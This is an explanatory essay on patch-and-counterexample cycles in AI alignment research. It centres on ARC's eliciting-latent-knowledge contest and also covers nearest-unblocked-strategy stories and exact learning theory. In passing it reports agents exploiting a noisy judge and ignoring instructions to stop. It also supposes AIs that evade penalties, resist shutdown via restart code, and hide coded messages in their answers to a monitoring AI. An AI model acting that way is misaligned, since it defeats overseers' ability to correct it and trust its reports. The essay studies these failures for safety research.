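# Patch-and-counterexample cycles that never reach a root cause

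## The builder–breaker game and how it can stall

The builder–breaker game is a way of doing theoretical research with two roles. The builder proposes a solution to a problem and repairs it when it fails. The breaker looks for cases where it fails. One person can play both roles, and philosophers have worked more or less like this since Plato. The names come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used them in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to describe how they tested their own ideas.

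A round is one proposal or repair, followed by one attempt to break it. In one version, which requires no experiments, the builder proposes a method of training an AI system, and the breaker answers with a counterexample. The counterexample describes a case where the proposal's stated conditions hold but the proposal fails. The builder can press for details and try to show that the case contradicts itself. If it does, the breaker has to find another. Otherwise, the builder has to change the proposal.

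Christiano and colleagues use the worst-case standard, under which any coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, however improbable it is. In an example from Abram Demski's comments on his post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the builder's argument needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, and the breaker replies that all ten land tails. The chance of that is one in 1,024, but it defeats the argument under the worst-case standard, as it would even with a billion coins. Demski also allows a milder game in which the builder argues for a probability and the breaker's counterexample must be likely enough to matter. In that game, all tails might still be a concern with ten coins, but not with a billion.

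Even under the worst-case standard, a failure story must be coherent. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes one of his own that was not. He was attacking a scheme that searches for models of the world that people can understand, and in his story the AI predicted everything by simulating atoms. This was impossible because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer. He changed the story so that the AI reasoned at a coarser level that was still alien to human concepts, and the scheme faced the same difficulty. He kept the objection, since it did not depend on the AI simulating atoms.

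Researchers accept such a harsh rule because they can't count on later experiments to expose their mistakes, as researchers in most sciences can. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. An over-optimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone noticed the error. The game is a quick substitute for experiments because thinking of one way for a method to fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) recommends the game to newcomers for these reasons and says that the patterns in the flaws become visible on their own after some time. That is optimistic, because people can play many rounds without seeing any pattern.

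### One cake, two games

Suppose a parent wants a rule for sharing a cake between two children, Ada and Ben, so that each gets a piece that they consider worth at least half the cake. The parent is the builder, and a friend is the breaker. The parent first proposes that Ada cut the cake into two pieces of equal weight and hand one to Ben.

| Round | The friend's counterexample | The parent's change to the rule |
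|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the cherries are at one end, and Ada keeps that end | The pieces must also have equal cherries |
| 2 | The icing is thicker on one side, and Ada keeps that side | They must also have equal icing |
| 3 | There is marzipan under one half only, and Ada keeps that half | They must also have equal marzipan |
| 4 | One half came out of the oven dry, and Ben gets it | They must also be equally moist |

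Each change is a patch, meaning that it blocks a particular counterexample without removing what made it possible. The icing, the marzipan and the dry half are variants of the cherries. A variant works for the same reason as an earlier counterexample and differs only in details the last patch did not cover. All four work because Ada both cuts the cake and decides who gets which piece, so any difference missing from the parent's list ends up in her favour. This is the root cause, the false assumption or missing property that makes a whole family of counterexamples possible. A stalled cycle is a run of rounds like these four, in which patches and variants alternate and nobody identifies the root cause. A cycle can stall even when, as in the table, every counterexample is valid and every patch blocks the one it was written for.

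The game can go differently from the cherries onward. This time the parent decides that cherries have very little to do with the problem and proposes that Ada cuts and Ben chooses. If Ada makes two pieces that she values equally, she gets half by her own valuation, whichever piece Ben leaves. Ben takes the piece he prefers, which is worth at least half to him. This argument doesn't depend on the ingredients, so it covers the icing, the marzipan and the dry half before anyone brings them up.

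The friend has to look elsewhere, and proposes a sugar figurine that cannot be cut and that both children want more than the rest of the cake. Ben takes the piece with the figurine, and Ada is left with less than half of the cake's value to her. The new rule fails too, but for a new reason. The argument assumed that Ada could make two pieces of equal value to her, and four rounds of patches never revealed that assumption. In the third round, the parent can state it as a condition or add enough loose sweets to make the two shares equal.

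Trying both rules on a new cake quickly shows the difference between them. This is a held-out test, meaning one the builder has not seen and could not have fitted the repair to. The patched rule works if the new cake is uneven in one of the five listed ways, while cut-and-choose works on any cake that Ada can divide into two pieces she considers equal.

### What a good breaker does

The friend could have ended the first game early by pointing out in round two that anything else Ada likes would serve as a counterexample just as well as icing. Demski wants breakers to behave like this. He treats the game as cooperative, with both players mapping the space of possible proposals and each mainly responsible for avoiding one kind of error, false positives or false negatives. He doesn't say which player has which, but presumably the breaker guards against accepting a plan that fails and the builder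 against discarding one that would work. On this view, a good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. For example, "Ada will keep whichever piece is better in some way you forgot to list" defeats every rule that consists of a list, while the cherries defeat only one rule.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar process, in which the breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies and the builder fills in details only if that proves hard. Christiano also counts it as a victory if he can unify his failure stories into an account of why the problem might be impossible to solve.

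Demski, however, thinks a fiddly technical objection is a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was hopeless should have given a broader counterexample. In a footnote, he concedes that a breaker may sense that the plan is doomed and still find only fiddly objections. He calls ruling out specific versions one at a time a fine type of progress, even if slow. That seems right when the number of versions is finite, but the parent's list is endless, so a friend who ruled them out one at a time would never finish.

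In the comments, the researcher TurnTrout worried about the opposite kind of waste, in which players treat each speculative danger as settled and design around it until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. For example, someone objects that an AI trained by reward might come to pursue the reward signal itself, and everyone concludes that training by reward can't work, instead of asking under what conditions the AI would turn out that way. Demski answered that the builder can contest a counterexample, and that if it rests on something testable, the builder's next move is to test it. TurnTrout granted that the complaint was based on memories of how the game was played in practice. Even so, builders can conclude too much from a counterexample.

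### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment theory describes a similar stalled cycle in which an AI system does the evading. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and add a penalty for administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise all prohibited drugs, and it considers inventing one that is not on the list. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to have a separate machine do the forcing, then paid humans, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin willingly. The programmers block all of these, and the AI goes back to helping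 with the rubbish, apparently fixed. But it keeps improving until it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

If X scores best and a penalty P excludes it, the next-best option is likely to be X′, the thing most like X that P misses. Yudkowsky's article gives three preconditions for this. Something must be searching for options that score well, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because one can list every square, so patching can work in a domain that small. Chess fails the third because a programmer can define a win.

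For the builder–breaker game, the most important part of the story is the period before the end when nobody finds a counterexample. The players can't tell from such a round alone whether the root cause is gone or the search just hasn't widened yet.

A companion article, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, calls a problem "patch-resistant" if most simple solutions just recreate the difficulty somewhere else. A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. The label usually rests on one of two diagnoses. The first is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason for the unwanted behaviour. For example, if designers penalise the AI for deleting the shutdown code, it writes code that restarts it afterwards, and if they also penalise it for running after shutdown, it builds a second agent to carry on the work. The second is that what the designers want is too complicated for any simple description, so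 each revised description has its own strange optimum.

The article also describes a case from the history of AI in which the patching did end. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. Researchers using formal logic tried to write rules by which an alarm suggests a burglar unless there was an earthquake, but they kept having to add special cases. Researchers could later derive all of these inferences from a single causal model, which represents what causes what and with what probability.

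Christiano commented under Yudkowsky's article that designs of the form "maximise this, except in these bad ways" look totally doomed, and that reasonable people will mostly work on something else. A good builder would do the same, but the cake example shows how a builder might keep patching, because each new patch is obvious and small.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong considers whether the patches themselves could point to the cause. His cleaning robot breaks a white vase and receives a rule against breaking white vases, then breaks a blue one, then a red one. Armstrong suggests having the robot infer from the list what the patches are collectively meant to forbid. More ambitiously, he asks whether a robot could get from "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" to a rule against imprisoning small children, and he leaves that open.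 A commenter pointed out that the inference works when the wrong generalisation is the more complicated one, as "white vases" is more complicated than "vases". But if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest hypothesis that fits may be "get the button pressed", which is wrong.

A builder with a list of counterexamples is in the same position as the robot. The four cake cases fit the rule "split every ingredient evenly" about as well as the rule "whoever cuts must not choose". But the even-split rule fails as soon as Ada squashes one half and hands it to Ben.

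The idea applies to a breaker evading a patch as well as to an agent evading a rule, because it depends on search. After a patch blocks one counterexample, the breaker will find a similar one close by, whatever their motives. The AI in Yudkowsky's story pursues happiness and gains nothing by telling the programmers what its plans have in common. But a human breaker in alignment research wants the problem solved, so they can pass up the easy variant, name the root cause and help draft the repair. When two people stall, it is therefore more likely that neither can see the root cause than that the breaker is withholding it.

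### Handing the game to AI systems

When the breaker is an AI system, the analogy may become close again, depending on what the system's trainers reward. This matters in practice because of automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built such agents for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. AARs are easiest to direct when they have a numerical score to raise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses benchmarks to judge whether a fix works, and contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

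The builder–breaker game seems to offer a way to judge answers to problems that have no benchmark. Its two roles are easy to separate. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one instance of a language model wrote counterexamples to definitions of words such as "friend" and another instance repaired the definitions, over thousands of cycles. Each round also produces something to score, which is part of the appeal of games as a format. *Re-Search* (2026) turns the search for research ideas into a two-player questioning game so that each step can be observed and measured.

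Scoring each round rewards both players for stalling. If the builder earns a point for each counterexample blocked and the breaker earns one for each valid counterexample, the stalled cake game ends with four points each, and both could keep scoring by playing on. Cut-and-choose blocks the whole family of counterexamples at once, so both players have fewer points to earn. The game can stall without collusion, because a narrow patch leaves room for the next variant even if nobody intends it to.

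Frequent scoring also gives an agent many chances to exploit the scorer. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), found agents resubmitting identical work because a language-model judge's scores varied between readings. The agents continued after the researchers told them to stop. A less noisy judge would not remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents have no hidden aims. In the builder–breaker game, such a mistake would most likely be a patch that reads like an explanation.

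Drucker and Mahowald told their models not to repair a definition by just listing exceptions. Over fifty rounds, the definitions still grew from an average of 11 words to 95 and became increasingly list-like. Their accuracy, as rated by another model, stopped rising after the second round.

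## Eliciting latent knowledge: a contest of 197 proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group, offered money to anyone willing to act as a builder on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. ARC published the rules, its counterexamples and the results, so readers can follow many builders as they repaired their proposals in response to a single breaker.

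### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video looks just as good if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent this trick somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted the picture. So ARC wants to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

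The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest on hard ones. ARC's breaker responds with a case in which the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The two networks use different variables, so the predictor's might describe what is at every point in space, while the people's describe diamonds and robbers.

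Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables that correspond to "the diamond is in the room" and reads their values. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would believe, and answers with that. In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is too good for a person to notice, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

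The builder first tries to fix this with better data. Someone who plans a trick knows more about it than an observer does, so the builder has people operate the vault and label what happened. The breaker describes a reporter that reasons as well as anyone can with human concepts, so it spots every trick a human could plan but misses those that only the AI could plan. Next, the builder has AI assistants help people learn more science. The breaker replies that training a large network may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any science people can follow. Finally, the builder has people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, and the breaker supposes that the best model has no variable for "diamond".

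After that, the builder stops changing the data and adds penalties meant to make the human simulator score worse than the direct translator.

| What training penalises | Why the human simulator should lose | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It must contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor is so large that translating from it is more complex still |
| Computation time | It must work everything out again from the video | Reasoning with human concepts is easy, and a huge predictor is slow to translate |
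| Use of late steps in the predictor's computation | It needs the finished video | The predictor can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | Any predictor supplies a video | It checks for the one predictor it expects and talks nonsense to the others |
| Inconsistency between answers about different situations | It treats each situation separately | It learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |

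ARC was unsure about the last row and called its argument there very far from watertight. Some consistency check might still make honesty the easiest policy.

### Rules against patching

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns these counterexamples into a list of nine features of a world in which ELK seems especially hard. For example, the predictor can be arbitrarily large, simulating a person's reasoning can take much less computation than translating into it, and some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. It won at least $5,000 if the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered if the proposal looked promising enough or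 took a new idea to break.

Some of these rules discouraged patching. A builder could not answer one counterexample and ignore the others, because all nine features applied together. When several entries shared an idea, ARC could post it with a counterexample that every later entry had to address. Before the contest opened, ARC had already paid a total of $11,000 for four existing proposals and added their counterexamples to the list. People could enter as often as they liked, but they would get little more than the prize for their best entry, so a series of small repairs would earn them little extra.

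ARC also told entrants that the breaker would probably describe a model that pursues exactly what the training rewards. ARC suspected that better data alone would never be enough and asked for methods of inspecting the model's internals. Entrants could even take the breaker's role by submitting a broad idea with a new counterexample that defeats the whole category.

A patch could still win the $5,000 prize, because the test was whether the breaker needed a new detail. That is easier to judge than whether the builder has found the root cause. Under the same rule, the parent in the cake example would have won a prize for "the pieces must also have equal cherries" if nobody had mentioned icing yet. The next parent would have had to deal with icing too. Rewarding patches seems a reasonable compromise for a contest partly meant to teach newcomers the game, but it makes the number of prizes weak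 evidence of how close anyone came to a solution.

### What came in

Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people by mid-January and $70,000 in prizes. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Excluding honourable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

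ARC was pleased with the entries and said that several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. It could sort about 90% of the proposals into fewer than twenty families, organised by the counterexamples that defeated them.

The convergence of the proposals is weaker evidence than it looks that the entrants had exhausted the good ideas, because they had all read the same long report, with its worked examples and hints about what to try next. Many of them also knew each other. One entrant later recalled people in Berkeley trading training strategies over lunch and dinner, and had some sympathy with the complaint that ELK had made people's thinking less independent.

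### Hidden messages

The most popular family of proposals started from a comparison of two worlds with the same predicted video, one with the diamond in the vault and one where a thief has replaced the camera feed. The human simulator gives the same answers about both worlds, while the direct translator gives different ones, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

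The breaker's reporter uses that internal state as a random seed to pick one of the many worlds that fit the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary a great deal, but people learn nothing from them. This counterexample was already on ARC's list, so the best of these proposals got only an honourable mention.

The repair was to reward variation only if it is useful. A second AI has to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations (the numbers passing through its network). Random answers shouldn't help much, especially if the second AI has too little computing power to work backwards from them. Alignment Research Center credits fifteen individuals and one team of three with versions of this idea, more than it credits with all the other prize-winning families it lists.

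But a reporter can hide messages in its phrasing. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The vault contains the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit to the second AI. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter can also answer yes or no according to a code. ARC thought such channels essentially always exist, so the breaker had made no new assumption, and these proposals also got only honourable mentions.

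Entrants responded by restricting the reporter to a small set of possible answers, or by removing anything from its answers that didn't affect their meaning. They also required the answers to fit together, so that the reporter could not vary each one independently. The reporter would then have to encode any message in a whole coherent description of the world, which might take too much computation to be worthwhile.

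The breaker looked for parts of the story that nothing else constrains. ARC's example was events on the dark side of the moon, which a reporter can invent without contradicting anything about the vault. A builder can ban questions unrelated to the task. But whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter could use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

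ARC paid prizes for proposals that got this far because the breaker now needed a further substantive assumption that there is an efficient way to encode messages in the choice of a plausible world. ARC conceded that there may not be one.

The counterexamples in this family are variants of each other. The second AI's score measures how much information gets through, not whether the answers are true, so any free choice left to the reporter can become a channel, and no repair changed that. Still, the series went better than the parent's list of ingredients. Icing is as easy to think of as cherries, but here the breaker started with a channel that is nearly always there and ended with one that may not work at all. The last round also moved the problem from phrasing, which hardly matters, to the question that people most need the reporter to answer honestly.

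### "Identical structure"

For another family of proposals, ARC had to decide what counts as a new counterexample. The human simulator needs the predicted video, while the direct translator needs intermediate results from earlier in the predictor's computation. In its report, ARC had already tried penalising reporters for relying on results from late in that computation. Several entrants instead penalised reporters for using too many of the predictor's activations.

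The old counterexample was a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter trained to answer early therefore reports what people will believe. The counterexample to the new proposal replaces time with the number of activations. For some inputs, determining what people will believe takes fewer activations than determining what is true, so a reporter trained to use few activations also reports what people will believe.

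The Alignment Research Center wrote that these are not technically the same counterexample but have "identical structure", and that this made it a little ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. It never had to settle the question in general, because most entries included other ingredients that needed a more complex counterexample.

That was too lenient on ARC. The two cases share a general form, which covers any resource whose use training might penalise. If working out what people will believe sometimes takes less of that resource than working out the truth, then the penalty pushes the reporter towards the belief in those cases. A breaker who stated this could defeat penalties on time, activations, memory and any other such resource in a single round, and a builder would know to look for a resource that working out the truth always uses less of. Under a rule that required only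 that the details differ, the counterexample to each penalty would have counted as new.

The next exchange in this family comes close to a stalled cycle. To stop the reporter from choosing convenient activations, the builder can fix in advance which ones it may read for each question. The breaker then describes a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of statements in an internal language, so nobody can say in advance where each fact will be. The builder therefore has to let the reporter choose after all, and the earlier counterexample applies again. Giving reporters random subsets of activations doesn't help if people's beliefs depend on far fewer activations than the truth does, because almost every subset large enough for honest translation is then also large enough for imitation.

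### Whether the cycle stalled

The contest does not strictly count as a cycle that never reached a root cause, because ARC had identified the root cause before the contest opened. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, so something else has to. In the worst case, a human simulator could fake every feature the builders had tried to reward, and doing so was easier than translating honestly.

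But knowing this did not help the entrants avoid it. ARC counters at least five of its families of proposals with the same argument. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, then simulating a person and also passing the new test can too. The argument covers the reporter that picks a random world, the one that scrambles its own code so that nobody can recognise it, the one trained with parts of its input missing, the one that imitates a more careful judge, and the one that starts honest and adds imitation when the predictor's way of computing changes. One entrant suggested training many reporters and picking out the unusual ones, on the theory that honest reporters would be rare. The reply was that there are exponentially many ways to alter a human simulator, and training is more likely to produce any one of them than the honest reporter.

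So the builders were patching a problem whose root cause everybody could name. The contest, with its 197 entries, was a good way to find out which features of a reporter can be faked, and ARC could have made most of its later counterexamples from the first few. The exceptions, where a builder might have won, were the entries that forced ARC to assume something it wasn't sure of, such as an efficient code for messages or a way to compress human beliefs that takes little computation.

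Under the rules, builders could also win by arguing that some of the nine features can't occur together. None of the proposal families that ARC describes uses this approach. Entrants may have found it harder to prove a combination impossible than to add another penalty, or they may have taken the list as given.

In the report, Paul Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano's own estimates were perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution exists and 25% that major progress would change their picture within a year. The contest did more to clarify why the problem is hard than to advance a solution.

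### Arguments about the worst case

The researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game leads players into a contorted corner of the solution space. One of his examples also involves diamonds. He conjectured that a network that has learned from ordinary data, and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond, would not start out with a detailed model of its own training. If the first updates motivate it to seek diamonds, it may never develop a motivation to pursue the reward signal. Turner accepted that this argument might fail, but he would rather find out when it fails than design an extremely complicated scheme to ensure that the network gains nothing by modelling the feedback. Many ELK proposals are schemes of this kind.

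Demski replied that the game is a way of searching, and that players should return to an idea they set aside if the alternatives go badly. He guessed that Turner's real point might be that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty that players try to settle by argument, and Turner agreed that this was most of his point. But Demski doubted that tests on current systems reveal much about far more capable ones, and compared them to judging the land beyond the next hill by looking only at the near side.

 

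The contest supports part of Turner's complaint. Entrants designed their proposals around nine pessimistic features, and ARC's summary describes no family of proposals that addressed how likely those features are. One entrant later said that ranking proposals by how much they reduce the risk would have felt more natural than discarding each one at its first counterexample. A worst-case solution, if one exists, also covers every milder case, which is the usual defence of the contest's approach. But that doesn't help someone who has to choose between several imperfect methods.

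Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that ARC's cases left out the hardest part of the problem. He expected AI systems to make sudden gains in ability by a route other than the training process ARC studies, much as human technology grew through culture rather than genes. A reporter that had worked until then could fail just as the system became dangerous, because the reporter would quickly lose the ability to read the system's concepts.

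Christiano replied that this was too vague to use. He listed four ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for plans internally or designing new algorithms, and said none looked fatal to ARC's approach. He asked for a description of what the AI would be computing, so that ARC could check whether a reporter would keep up. Another commenter objected that researchers who always work on the parts they can make concrete may never reach the hard part, and that they should look for what similar failures have in common. Christiano said ARC does this every day but needs a collection of failures to start from. Nobody had yet shown him a proposal that survived the concrete problems and failed only for Soares's reason.

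Both sides want to find root causes but disagree about how many counterexamples they need first. Christiano's demand keeps researchers from redesigning everything around a hunch, but it also excludes from the list any root cause that nobody can yet illustrate.

### After the contest

In November 2022, nine months after the contest closed, Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different approach to the vault problem. Researchers would try to explain why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, then flag any case where it predicts this for a different reason. They would not need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, described the attraction as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

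This is a better repair than another penalty because it doesn't depend on listing the ways a reporter can cheat. But it needs a definition of "explanation" that works for a neural network. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argued that, given a formal definition and a way to verify explanations, finding them becomes a search problem with an easily computed objective, but the definition was still missing.

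The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also worked on estimating the probability of rare disasters. Its *Competing with sampling* considers a model M, inputs x from a distribution D, and a detector C that estimates how likely an output is to be catastrophic. The aim is to calculate the average of C(M(x)) over D and train the model to lower it. If a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will probably miss it. A model smarter than C could also find outputs that fool the detector.

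In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025) explained why he had become sceptical after working at ARC for a little more than a year. In the second post of the series, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he says that what counts as a sufficient explanation is always a little fuzzy, and that ARC uses the two tasks to make the question concrete. He also argues that any search for explanations has limited computing power, so it needs a way to prioritise parts of a model's behaviour. He considers this problem crucial, extremely hard and unsolved.

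ARC has since moved to simpler problems. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes ARC's work on small networks with random weights and a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, "mechanistic" methods, which work from the structure of the computation, can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can.

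The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post whose author speaks only for himself, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 60, sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic method starts from the assumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to each other, so only the checked scores affect the estimate, which is 60/2³⁰, or almost zero. The same caution about unchecked cases makes sense for a model that might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

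If those starting assumptions are wrong, ARC expects a structural reason, which researchers can add to the estimator as advice. Adding advice could become patching again, with one piece for each failure, unless the advice also improves estimates for cases that nobody has examined. According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" because neither the author nor, as far as he can tell, anyone else at ARC can explain in detail how it would work.

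One of the contest's counterexamples remains a problem. Some entrants wanted to reject any reporter that another AI could easily adapt to predict human behaviour, and the breaker answered with a reporter whose code was scrambled beyond recognition. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled this way, and this would also defeat ARC's newer methods if they had only the finished network to work from. ARC plans to watch the network throughout training and record each structure as it forms. If that works, it would deal with every way of scrambling the code at once, because the researchers would have seen the structure before anything could hide it.

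## Learning from counterexamples: how many rounds a loop can waste

Nobody can say how many more rounds the ELK contest would have needed, because nobody has a list of the possible proposals. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, has a simpler version of the game in which such a list exists, so we can count the rounds. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner, equivalent to the builder, who has to identify an unknown set from a known list of candidates. The learner states one candidate as a hypothesis. A teacher, equivalent to the breaker, either confirms it or returns a counterexample, which is an element that belongs to the hypothesis or to the true set but not to both. After a counterexample, the learner states another hypothesis.

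In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. Suppose the learner's hypothesis is "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". The teacher can reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the hypothesis but loses. The teacher may return any valid counterexample, so a learning method has to work whichever ones it receives. Its final answer must also be exactly right, which is why theorists call this exact learning.

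### A lock with 1,024 settings

A lock has ten switches, each up or down, and exactly one of the 1,024 settings opens it. The learner may only make guesses of the form "this setting opens the lock and no other does".

A wrong guess has two counterexamples: the guessed setting, which doesn't open the lock, and the correct setting, which does. An unhelpful teacher always returns the guessed setting. That removes only one candidate, so the teacher can return 1,023 counterexamples before the learner knows the answer, whatever order the learner guesses in. Angluin shows that the learner does no better if they can also ask whether particular settings work.

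If the learner may also guess the empty set, meaning that no setting opens the lock, the teacher's first reply can reveal the answer. The learner knows this guess is false, but the only counterexample to it is the setting that opens the lock, so the teacher has to return that setting. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) returns to the example to make this point.

Both games use the same lock and teacher, but 24 candidates remain after 1,000 rounds of the first game, while the second ends after one counterexample. The language in which the learner can state hypotheses therefore matters more here than the number of rounds. It also follows that a builder can gain by proposing something they know is wrong, if every counterexample to it would be informative, but a builder who earns points for surviving attacks has no reason to do this.

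### The halving algorithm

Guessing the empty set follows from a general method that Angluin describes, the halving algorithm. The learner keeps a list of all hypotheses that fit the counterexamples so far, and its next guess includes an element only if more than half of those hypotheses include it. Any counterexample is then an element that at least half of the listed hypotheses got wrong, and the learner removes those hypotheses. With N hypotheses, the learner needs at most log₂ N rounds, rounded up, whichever counterexamples the teacher chooses. That is 10 rounds for 1,024 hypotheses and 20 for a million.

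In the lock example, each setting opens the lock under only one of the 1,024 hypotheses. The majority vote is therefore against every setting, so the learner proposes the empty set. The first counterexample then removes 1,023 hypotheses, and the learner doesn't need the other nine rounds.

A different problem can use all ten. Suppose a shelf holds any load up to some limit, a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 1,024. The majority vote gives a limit of 512 kg. If the teacher replies that the shelf also holds 513 kg, that leaves 512 possible limits, and the next guess halves them again.

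A learner who repairs the hypothesis as little as possible does much worse. They first guess that the limit is 1,024, and the teacher replies that a load of 1,024 breaks the shelf. They lower the guess to 1,023, and the teacher replies that 1,023 breaks it too. If the true limit is 1, this takes 1,023 rounds. The rounds are wasted because each repair gives up only what the last counterexample disproved. The language isn't the cause in this case, since the learner could have guessed 512 at any time.

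Small repairs can also work well. Suppose some switches on another ten-switch lock have no effect, so its rule might be "switch 3 up and switch 7 down". Each switch must be up, must be down or doesn't matter, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules. The learner first guesses that nothing opens the lock, and the teacher has to reply with a setting that does. The learner then guesses that only this setting works. If that is wrong, the teacher must return another setting that opens the lock, and any switch on which the two settings differ can't matter. The learner drops those switches from the rule and guesses again. Each counterexample after the first eliminates at least one of the ten switches, so the learner needs at most 11 counterexamples.

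This is a simple case of a method that Angluin gives for rules made of many short conditions. The learner starts with every possible condition and strikes out the ones that a counterexample violates. She shows that, for these rules, this produces the same guesses as the majority vote without any list of hypotheses. If the teacher said only "wrong" each time, without giving a counterexample, the learner could again need 1,023 guesses.

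A long run of small repairs doesn't prove that a cycle has stalled. The cycle with the switches ends after at most 11 rounds, while the one with the cake can continue indefinitely because the parent sharing it can always think of another ingredient.

### When the majority has no short description

The halving algorithm usually has far too many remaining hypotheses to store. The majority's guess may also fall outside the original class, as the empty set does when every hypothesis in the class is a single setting. A learner who may only guess members of the class then loses the guarantee of ten rounds.

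Angluin's 1990 paper shows that this happens in much richer classes, including the sets of strings accepted by finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. She constructs collections of such sets in which every member has a short description but their majority vote does not. For every guess of reasonable length, there is a string on which very few members agree with the guess. The teacher returns that string, which eliminates only the guess and those few members. She calls such replies uninformative counterexamples. Because of them, no method that relies on hypotheses and counterexamples alone can identify the correct set in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

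If the learner can also ask whether a particular string belongs to the set, a method called L\* can identify any finite automaton in polynomial time. These questions aren't enough on their own, because the automaton might accept only one string, like a password, and the learner would have to try every possible string to find it. A builder who only submits complete proposals may therefore be wasting rounds that a few questions about particular cases would save.

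### A verifier that never stops adding facts

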